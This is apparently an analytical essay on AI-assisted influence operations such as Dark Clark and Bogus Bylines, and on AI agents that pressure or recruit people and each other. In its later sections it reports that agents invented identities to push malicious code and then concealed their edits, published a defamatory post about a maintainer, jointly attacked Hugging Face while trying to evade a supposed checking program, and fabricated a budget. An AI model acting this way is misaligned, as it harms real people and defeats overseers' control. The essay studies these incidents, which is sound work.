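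The disagreement is therefore about whether AI personas can attract an audience of their own, for instance by being entertaining or helpful in a community for months before they mention politics. The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from personas that made little attempt to do this. The romance-scam experiment is some evidence that a model could keep strangers interested, but its participants had agreed to a week of conversation. Members of a real online group can ignore a newcomer, and nobody has published a good measurement of how they respond to AI personas.

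### What the companies can't see

Most of this evidence comes from AI companies, which report only operations that they catch on their own models. If careful operators are harder to catch, the reports will make operators in general look clumsy. The size of the bias depends on the detection rates:

share of skilled operations among those caught = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the share of all operations that are skilled, a is the chance of catching a skilled one, and b is the chance of catching a clumsy one. To take invented numbers, if 10% of operations are skilled and companies catch 5% of those and 50% of the rest, then skilled operations make up about 1% of the cases caught, or about a ninth of their true share.

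The choice of which cases to publish creates an opposite bias, toward inventive operations. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical examples. The pool they were chosen from may still lack the best operations, and readers cannot tell which bias is larger.

Reach is also hard to judge. AI companies often find an operation while people are still preparing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. Some campaigns may have reached nobody because the company banned them first. Others continue after a ban. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the Nine-emdash Line network still posting after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

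The reports can also mislead about how work is divided between people and models. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned of this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. People may have done some tasks because the model refused them, and a less restricted model might have done those tasks just as well. The law-enforcement user also described running Chinese open-weight models, which operators can install on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use.

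Companies have their own interests too. OpenAI's June report concerns campaigns that attacked data centres, which its business needs, and OpenAI itself. Its low estimate of the campaigns' reach is more believable because a high one would have been more useful to a company that wanted to discredit its critics.

Comparisons within a single operation suffer less from these problems. All six Fish Food posts came from the same prompt and the same detected operation, so selective detection cannot easily explain why one had 150,000 views and another had 57. Comparing DC Weekly's output before and after September 2023 has the same advantage. Social media platforms could make many more such comparisons, because they can track an account's posts and audience regardless of which model wrote the text.

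## Front organisations that recruit real people

Some operators recruit real people as well as inventing personas. They set up a front organisation, which looks independent but which they secretly run, and hire staff who don't know whom they are working for. Unlike fake accounts, these staff have real names, careers, and acquaintances who can vouch for them. If standing makes influence operations succeed, an operation with such recruits should reach more people than one that uses only invented personas.

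"Dark Clark", a Russia-origin operation in Latin America, is the most elaborate recent example. OpenAI disclosed it on 8 October 2026 and placed it in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation the company had disrupted before. Dark Clark recruited real people, but they do not seem to have produced its unusually wide reach.

### The research centre in Latin America

The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also wanted to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. One arm of the operation, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on the region's Indian diaspora and relations with India, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

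The centre's supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The operators used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers interviewed experts in the region and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. OpenAI believes the staff worked in good faith and did not know that Russians employed them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

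The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, which discussed salaries and decisions about whom to hire and dismiss. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article that relays NBC News, OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the centre and were not just working for it or watching it. The operators exaggerated elsewhere in their reports, but they had less reason to invent salaries and staffing decisions than to invent successes.

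People therefore did most of the work that required social skill. The researchers had to get experts to talk to them, and somebody had to recruit and supervise the researchers while pretending to be Mia Clark. News accounts describe ChatGPT writing up the centre's work, but not managing its staff.

Playing Mia Clark probably took less skill than running a romance scam, because Mia Clark could pay a salary, while a scammer has only conversation to keep a stranger interested. Many people seldom or never meet their employer, and regular pay gives them a good reason not to ask questions.

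The researchers' ignorance also made them convincing, so the operators did not need skilled liars. Even an expert who read people well would have found no sign of deceit during an interview, because the interviewer sincerely wanted to know about the Indian diaspora.

It is unclear what the operators gained from the centre. Research on the Indian diaspora does not obviously harm Ukraine. They may have wanted the centre to build a respectable record before they used it for propaganda, or they may have wanted access to the experts. News accounts include no audience figures for the centre's articles, and the episode that attracted a politician's attention began with emails to schools.

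### From a Peruvian school to the European Parliament

In Peru, the operators said they had used a fake email address for Lima's regional education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine. The emails asked for the events to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist who led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles detest him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

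| What happened | Who acted | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Schools received emails telling them to hold the events | The operators | The operators' reports |
| Some schools complied and sent back photographs | School staff | The operators' reports |
| The outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place | Peruvian journalists | The published article |
| A Polish outlet reported the event | Polish journalists | The published article |
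| A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera | The politician | His or her public comment |

The emails relied on authority, since a head teacher will often follow an instruction from the education authority without much persuasion. The wording had to look official, which a language model can help with. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* reports that ChatGPT wrote some of the operation's texts to match the language and institutional style of a particular country.

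After that, people outside the operation spread the story for their own reasons. A Peruvian school celebrating Bandera was strange enough to interest a local journalist. It was also an obvious story for a Polish outlet and a useful one for a politician whose voters dislike Bandera. The operators claimed to have placed the stories in both countries, so they may have approached journalists too, but the journalists had a real event to report.

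The choice of Bandera is the best sign of social judgement in the episode, because few subjects were more likely to get a story from Lima noticed in Warsaw. But Moscow has invoked Bandera for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, so the operators may have used a stock theme and been lucky with the Polish reaction. Even if they planned that reaction, they needed only general knowledge of Polish history, not knowledge of the politician who eventually responded.

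None of the news accounts describes the centre's researchers as playing any part in this. The Category 5 rating is therefore little evidence of what the operators gained by recruiting them.

The operators claimed to have used another false email address to persuade schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found matching reports in the Ecuadorian media and a denial from the education ministry, according to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*.

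They also made fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, an employee of the state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water in La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

With so many attempts, a high rating becomes easier to reach, because the Breakout Scale records the furthest that any of an operation's content has spread. If each attempt has a chance p of drawing a comment from a politician, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

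chance of at least one comment = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success (both input figures are invented). An operation that is only mediocre at judging what will catch on can therefore reach Category 5 if it keeps trying.

### Credit for other people's work

The operators asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. According to Lautman, they took credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had earlier linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman behind the Internet Research Agency.

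These claims may have been false, or Dark Clark may have been part of Politology. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, which may have been because they belonged to it or because they envied it. OpenAI could not tell whether the same organisation was behind both.

OpenAI checked the operators' claims against news reports, fact-checks and official denials. This can show that an event happened, but it does less to show who caused it, because operators who steal credit take it from events in the news. Every stolen claim will then match a press report, while some of their real work will have gone unnoticed. Let g be the number of genuine claims, m the share of those that the press covered, and f the number of stolen claims:

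genuine share of the claims that match press reports = g × m / (g × m + f)

Suppose operators make 20 claims, 12 genuine and 8 stolen, and the press covered half of the genuine ones and all of the stolen ones. Of the 20 claims, 60% are genuine, but of the 14 that match a press report, only 6 are genuine, or 43%. In this invented case, an investigator who kept only the matching claims would end up with a less reliable list.

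Records from before an event are better evidence. If an operator asked ChatGPT for the script of a fake recording and the recording appeared a week later, OpenAI's logs would connect the two. ChatGPT helped write audio scripts and forged documents for this operation. For the Peruvian emails, however, news accounts cite only the operators' own reports and later press coverage.

OpenAI nevertheless calls the Peruvian event a Russian fake, and it is probably right, since a school in Lima has little reason to celebrate Bandera without being told to. If a different Russian group sent the emails, Dark Clark's rating is too high, but the story would still have reached the European Parliament through a faked authority, a real event and willing journalists.

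The false claims were also meant to persuade the operators' superiors, so whoever pays for such an operation may know less about its results than OpenAI does. In KJZZ's report, Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, describes underlings who used AI to get out of work, which helped get them caught.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed "Bogus Bylines", an operation that originated in Iran. It resembled the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, though OpenAI could not identify the firm. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles.

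Getting an article accepted looks like a social task, because a freelance writer has to work out what an editor wants and present the piece accordingly. ChatGPT did much of this tailoring for the operators, editing English drafts to meet the requirements of particular outlets and then writing the emails to the editors. In at least one case, it also wrote a biography for an invented journalist. The operators supplied the drafts and probably chose the outlets.

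It is unusually easy to find out what an editor wants, because many outlets publish instructions for contributors and anyone can read their past articles. A model can learn most of what it needs from these texts, whereas it might have to know a politician for a long time to learn what worries them.

Linvill thinks AI saved the Iranians effort and also gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that the tools made both operations' work quicker and more fluent but found that their methods largely resembled those in use before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Both can be right, since pitching articles under a false name is an old method that fluent English makes easier.

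The number of articles does not show how good the pitches were, because nobody has published the number of rejections. A hundred acceptances from 150 pitches would be impressive for any freelance writer, whereas a hundred from 5,000 would mainly reflect how easy it is to send emails.

Some of the articles did not need an editor's approval. An invented journalist posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up to post and staff do not review posts before they appear. The Middle East Monitor, a British publication, is a better example of editors accepting the work. It ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to NBC News. By then the journalists had a published record, which could help a later pitch, so the operators may have gradually built some standing for them.

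That standing would not have survived much checking. "Ervin B. Hoskins" described himself as an American freelance writer and had accounts on X and Instagram. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that Instagram's information placed his account in Iran, and that X's showed his account connected through an Android app for West Asia. Editors who published him had evidently paid more attention to the article than to who wrote it. The Middle East Monitor says it is now strengthening its safeguards. If editors started asking new contributors for a video call, operators would need someone with a plausible past who could appear on camera, or a convincing imitation of such a person.

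The same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments about the war, in English and Persian. Most comments got only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. Both had the same operators, subject and model, so where they were published probably explains much of the difference in rating. The articles were also longer, and the operators may have taken more trouble over them.

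### Borrowed scholars and partners who never agreed

The International Burke Institute, the Russia-linked institute mentioned earlier, tried to look like a research organisation by listing scholars it had not hired, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI exposed it in August 2026. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The ChatGPT users who promoted it very likely worked from Russia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

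OpenAI examined 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, was by Kate Hooper and two other researchers. The institute attributed it to Kate Howell and used a photograph of a real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. A person or a program had apparently confused the two names. Another article called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

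The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the articles, but not the articles themselves. They also used it to write replies to real writers on Substack, which usually asked people to follow the institute. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

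If a front organisation lists people without their knowledge, anyone who contacts them can discover the deception. A journalist from Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Brandt notes that UNICEF denied being a partner. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts from her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, who had never heard of the institute.

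The Social Research Center would have passed the same test, because a reporter who phoned one of its researchers would have reached a real person who could truthfully confirm that she worked there and had written the article. This is probably the main advantage of recruiting people over borrowing their names, although it does not bring the organisation any readers.

The contrast is not absolute, because the institute may have had some people of its own. OpenAI found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences and submitted articles on its behalf. Their relationship to the operators in Russia is unclear. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, said the operators also tried to plant invented papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites.

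"Stop News", another Russia-origin operation, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. In 2024, OpenAI placed it in Category 3, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to "information partnerships" with it. Such agreements would have been small alliances that somebody had to negotiate.

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the British sites to add content without the administrators' knowledge, which required technical skill rather than skill at winning partners. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) therefore lowered the rating to Category 2.

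The correction came about a year after the original rating. Dark Clark's rating is much newer, so outside researchers have had little time to test the claims behind it.

### Recruiting without a language model

Operators recruited unwitting people before they had chatbots. The Internet Research Agency's rallies around the 2016 US election are the best-documented example. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, described the method in his 2019 report. Posing as an American activist, the operators announced a rally on social media and wrote to followers asking them to come. They then asked someone who showed interest to coordinate it on the day, saying that the activist could not attend. They told journalists to speak to the coordinator and afterwards posted photographs of the event.

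Agency staff did all of this in conversation with real people. For a rally in Florida, they paid one American to build a cage on a truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform, according to the 2018 US indictment. They had to keep their cover stories consistent and notice who might be willing to do more. They also recruited people who already agreed with the cause and needed only a date and a task, which is easier than changing someone's mind.

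Mueller found that some rallies drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. The two opposing Houston rallies were among the small ones. Human operators working with real local organisers could therefore get strangers to attend rallies but could not reliably draw a crowd.

KJZZ reports that OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to PeaceData, a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency. PeaceData used invented editors with computer-generated faces to hire real freelance journalists, who wrote under their own names and did not know they were working for a Russian operation.

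The freelancers brought real bylines but only a small audience. When Facebook removed PeaceData's 13 accounts and two pages in September 2020, after a tip from the FBI, the pages had about 14,000 followers. Facebook said the network was still in the early stages of building an audience, so it might have grown with more time. Still, neither PeaceData nor the centre provides evidence that hiring real writers attracts readers.

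The method of recruitment hardly changed in the six years between PeaceData and Dark Clark. In both cases, an invented manager offered paid work to people who had ordinary reasons to accept it. Language models sped up the paperwork, but they seem to have made little difference to how the operators won their recruits' trust.

### Judgement, standing or placement

Placement in established media is the explanation for wide reach that best fits these operations. The Peruvian story and the Iranian articles spread through news outlets that already had readers. Some of those outlets also promoted the Iranian articles on their social media accounts, which gave the operators access to more people. The Burke Institute and Stop News relied mainly on their own accounts and received lower ratings.

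Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself, which puts an operation in a higher category if it gets into mainstream media, however few people read the article. A TikTok video from the accounts linked to Stop News had 63,300 views, but the operation was only in Category 2. The Iranian articles in Category 4 often drew little reaction on social media, according to 24 Chasa, and some may well have had fewer readers than the video had views. A fair comparison would need the outlets' readership figures for these articles, which nobody has published.

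To place a story, operators also need an editor to accept it. The outlet's standing then makes the story more credible to readers, whoever wrote it. The operators in Peru gained this credibility with a faked instruction and a real event, and the Iranians did so with passable articles and well-tailored emails. Both operations required some judgement about what officials, journalists or editors would accept, but much of this was general knowledge about institutions, and ChatGPT supplied part of it in the Iranian case.

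The case that the recruits' standing mattered is weaker. The operation with the most real staff got the highest rating, but through a channel in which the staff had no known part. PeaceData's freelancers published under their own names and reached few people. Recruits probably helped in ways that the Breakout Scale doesn't measure, by making a front organisation harder to expose and by getting experts to talk to it. To find out how much they helped, researchers could ask the experts who agreed to an interview with the centre why they did so, and whether they would have answered the same questions from Mia Clark.

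## AI agents that press, recruit or join others on their own

In the operations described so far, people set the aims and usually decided whom to approach, even when a model wrote every word. In 2026, investigators also reported on AI agents that pressured or recruited others without anyone telling them to. These cases come closer to testing a machine's own social judgement, because the agent chose whom to approach, when, and what to say.

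### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

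In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but its maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. It also tried to contact other people directly. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused harm.

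Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI thinks the agent tried deception because it kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but agents also behaved this way in runs with sound instructions.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, however. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The report is therefore close to a single case as evidence of how agents press people.

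In that case the agent had worked out that a person stood in its way and that several voices might be more persuasive than one. Both points are general knowledge about people, and the personas it invented had no history that would give anyone a reason to listen to them. Better social skills might not have helped, because the maintainer might have refused the same code from anybody. AISI warns that in several instances only human vigilance prevented success, so one refusal is weak evidence that such pressure usually fails.

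It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its clumsiness may be a poor guide to how it would treat someone it knew to be real. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests but intends to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

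### An agent that attacked its reviewer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement, and he closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

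The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own accounts. Shambaugh charted its activity to find out whether a person was steering it. He reports on The Shamblog that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

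The pattern rules out a person typing everything by hand, but the chart would look much the same if someone had sent one instruction in the eighth hour.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the affair a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had wanted to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source projects. His account fits Shambaugh's view, but an anonymous operator has an obvious interest in playing down his part. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, had contained a great deal of activity by humans posing as AI, which is another reason for caution.

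Most likely, a person chose the agent's purpose, gave it accounts and left it running, and the agent then wrote the attack by itself. Confirming or ruling this out would require a full record of what the operator told the agent.

The accusation of gatekeeping was shrewd, whoever chose it, because it can hurt the many open-source projects that pride themselves on welcoming newcomers and judging code on its merits. But the attack was a poor way to win over the one person whose approval the code needed, especially for a minor improvement that the project had marked as a good first task for new contributors. It would have been more sensible to ask what help was welcome.

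The post attracted attention. Ars Technica published an article about the affair, then withdrew it because it contained quotes that an AI had made up. But an agent needs someone's consent to get code accepted and doesn't need it to attack his reputation, so it can be good at harassment and still have little ability to win support.

### What two years of useful work achieved

The attacker who targeted XZ Utils did win a maintainer's support. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems, and one man, Lasse Collin, had maintained it in his own time for years. Patches from other people often waited a long time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from the project's public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

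Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, followed by others that still seem fine in retrospect. By late April 2022 Collin had accepted four of them. Then "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" began complaining about slow progress on the project's mailing list, and later they urged Collin to hand over the work. Neither name is known to appear anywhere outside these messages, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to get Jia Tan more control.

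Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but his timeline suggests that Collin was already leaning towards giving Jia Tan a bigger role. It lists seven messages from the two accounts between 22 April and 22 June. On 19 May, after only two of them, Collin wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and "might have a bigger role in the future". By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. The pressure probably sped up the change, but Collin would hardly have given a stranger the same role.

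| | AISI's agent | MJ Rathbun | "Jia Tan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the pressure began | At most four days | Hours or days | Nearly six months |
| Useful work beforehand | None reported | One small proposal | Four accepted patches, and more help in private |
| Form of pressure | Several invented identities | A public attack | Emails from two apparently invented users |
| What would have satisfied it | Approving a malicious change | Accepting a rejected change | Handing work to a willing helper |
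| Result | Refusal | Refusal | A maintainer's role |

AISI's agent failed and Jia Tan succeeded, though both used invented supporters, so the fake supporters alone can't explain the difference. Collin could easily satisfy his critics by letting someone helpful who was already there take over, which didn't require him to approve anything suspicious. The maintainer in AISI's case could end the pressure only by accepting the code that looked wrong.

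The timing also helped. On 8 June Collin had told the list about his long-term mental health problems and reminded people that the project was an unpaid hobby. Dennis Ens replied with sympathy and suggested that he pass on part of the work. That reply is the clearest sign of someone judging a particular person's state of mind, although Collin had stated his difficulty openly. The messages from Jigar Kumar were merely rude, and Collin pushed back against them.

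By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add code without persuading a maintainer to approve it. Jia Tan waited almost another 14 months before hiding the malicious code. In March 2024 more unknown accounts appeared and urged Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the new release, and Debian did so. The next day a developer, Andres Freund, traced a technical fault to the hidden code. Nobody seems to have detected the deception from their dealings with Jia Tan.

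Jia Tan's identity was false, but the record of work and the relationship with Collin were real, and together they gave the attacker most of what standing usually provides. Earning them mostly took labour, though it also took some judgement, notably in picking an overworked maintainer.

An AI agent could supply that kind of labour far more cheaply. AISI's agent had no reason to try, because its task would have ended long before two years of patches could help it, so the comparison doesn't show that agents can't be patient. A long record may also become less persuasive as useful code becomes easier to produce, and an account that looks automated may never get the chance to build one.

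XZ Utils is also a single case, and it is famous because it nearly succeeded. Nobody knows how many other attackers have sent helpful patches for a year and failed.

### Inviting people openly

AI agents have also asked people for help without hiding what they were. In AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, several agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025 the agents decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park on 18 June.

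The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. They were much worse at the practical arrangements. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues, and one venue turned out to cost $7,500. They had no money, because OpenAI's o3 had made up their budget. AI Digest's staff eventually told them to stop looking and choose a park.

o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents searched for it for four days, although several humans told them that it had never existed. Visitors to the chat had to teach the agents how to paste a working link to the sign-up form, AI Digest reports. Two days before the event the agents thought nobody was coming, until one of them checked the form and found eight sign-ups.

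Finding volunteers was comparatively easy. One agent tweeted that it needed someone to run the event on the day, and Larissa Schiavo, an event organiser, offered. Another emailed two people who had signed up, and both said yes. These requests needed no deception and little knowledge of the people involved. The event was also a strong draw regardless of how well the agents wrote, since AI Digest presents it as the first event AI ever organised.

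For a follow-up in June 2026, AI Digest gave newer agents $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) includes an AI-written day-by-day account, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. According to that account, the agents settled on a venue within hours, and one caught a mistake in the address before it appeared on the flyers. More than 70 people signed up, but only 15 came.

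The later event drew fewer people than the chaotic one the year before, even though it had better agents, a budget and an experienced organiser. Two events can't establish a trend, and turnout may have fallen because the idea was no longer new. But competent planning evidently did not draw a crowd, and sign-ups had reached 37 only after AI Digest advertised the event to its newsletter readers.

During the evening, the agents had trouble with timing. One took 69 seconds to respond to its cue because it was condensing its memory, and another missed its turn. When a guest held up a coat hanger, three agents each misidentified it as something different. Hosting an event well takes social judgement, but these agents could barely see the room, so the evening tested their equipment at least as much as their judgement.

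### Agents that joined other agents

Agents seem to have recruited each other far more easily than they recruited people. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. A much larger case occurred earlier that month at OpenAI, which had set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as instructed.

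OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% took part.

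An agent stuck on an impossible task started the board by asking for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. A newcomer with the same task and a larger computing budget then took over the first agent's notes and started assigning work. While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

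The agents also developed rules for working together. Shared projects had an "owner", and any agent could call for a "hold" or a "veto". One agent invented a personal mailbox that nobody used, but the practice spread after another agent had the same idea hours later. After some confusion over who had posted what, at least 19 agents adopted a way of signing messages so that others could check the sender.

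These arrangements often worked, but sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote shared work or ignored a hold.

Very little of this required one agent to work out what another privately wanted, because senders usually stated their task, what they could offer and what they needed. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting to learn how OpenAI would score their work, but only 25 as acting on a direct assignment and 21 as mentioning helping the others. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. If the figures are roughly right, most recruits joined because they already wanted what the attack might provide.

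In a few episodes the agents' interests did conflict, and these look more like real persuasion. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of any agent that ran them, so a coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent seems to have kept its promise, unlike models playing Diplomacy, which often broke theirs.

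The agents could also restrain one another. One proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan. But such ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none of them alerted a human to the attack.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. They warn that the model's reading may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The number of agents that took part is probably more reliable than any account of why they took part.

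### Why similar models are an easy case

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model tend to interpret a message the same way and find the same plan sensible. An agent can therefore get a fair idea of how a copy will respond by considering how it would respond itself, which people forming an alliance usually can't do with each other.

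The agents were not rivals either, since one agent's success took nothing away from another's, whereas only one player can win outright at Diplomacy. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments from strangers.

Even the sacrifices demanded less of the agents than they appear to. An agent that gives any weight to the others' success should volunteer for a risky experiment when

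w × N × q > c

Here c is the chance of success the agent would give up, N is the number of agents the experiment could help, and q is how much the experiment would raise each one's chance. The weight w is how much the agent values another agent's success compared with its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of success left and that the experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's success at least 1/150 as much as its own. If it still had a 50% chance, it would have to value another's success about 1/6 as much as its own. Many of these agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little to give up. One that agreed to end its run early reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

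The board was a weak test of alliance-building because the agents' interests differed so little, though they could refuse to cooperate and a few did. A stronger test would mix models from several companies, give them conflicting goals and let some of them gain by lying. The board's members were poorly prepared for such a test, because for most of the period anybody could post under any name, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

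Because the agents were similar, they were also prone to the same mistakes. Much of their joint effort went into getting around a program they expected to read the record of their work and reject improper solutions, and hundreds of them spent days on this. They had got the idea of such a program from a published paper about the tasks, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using one.
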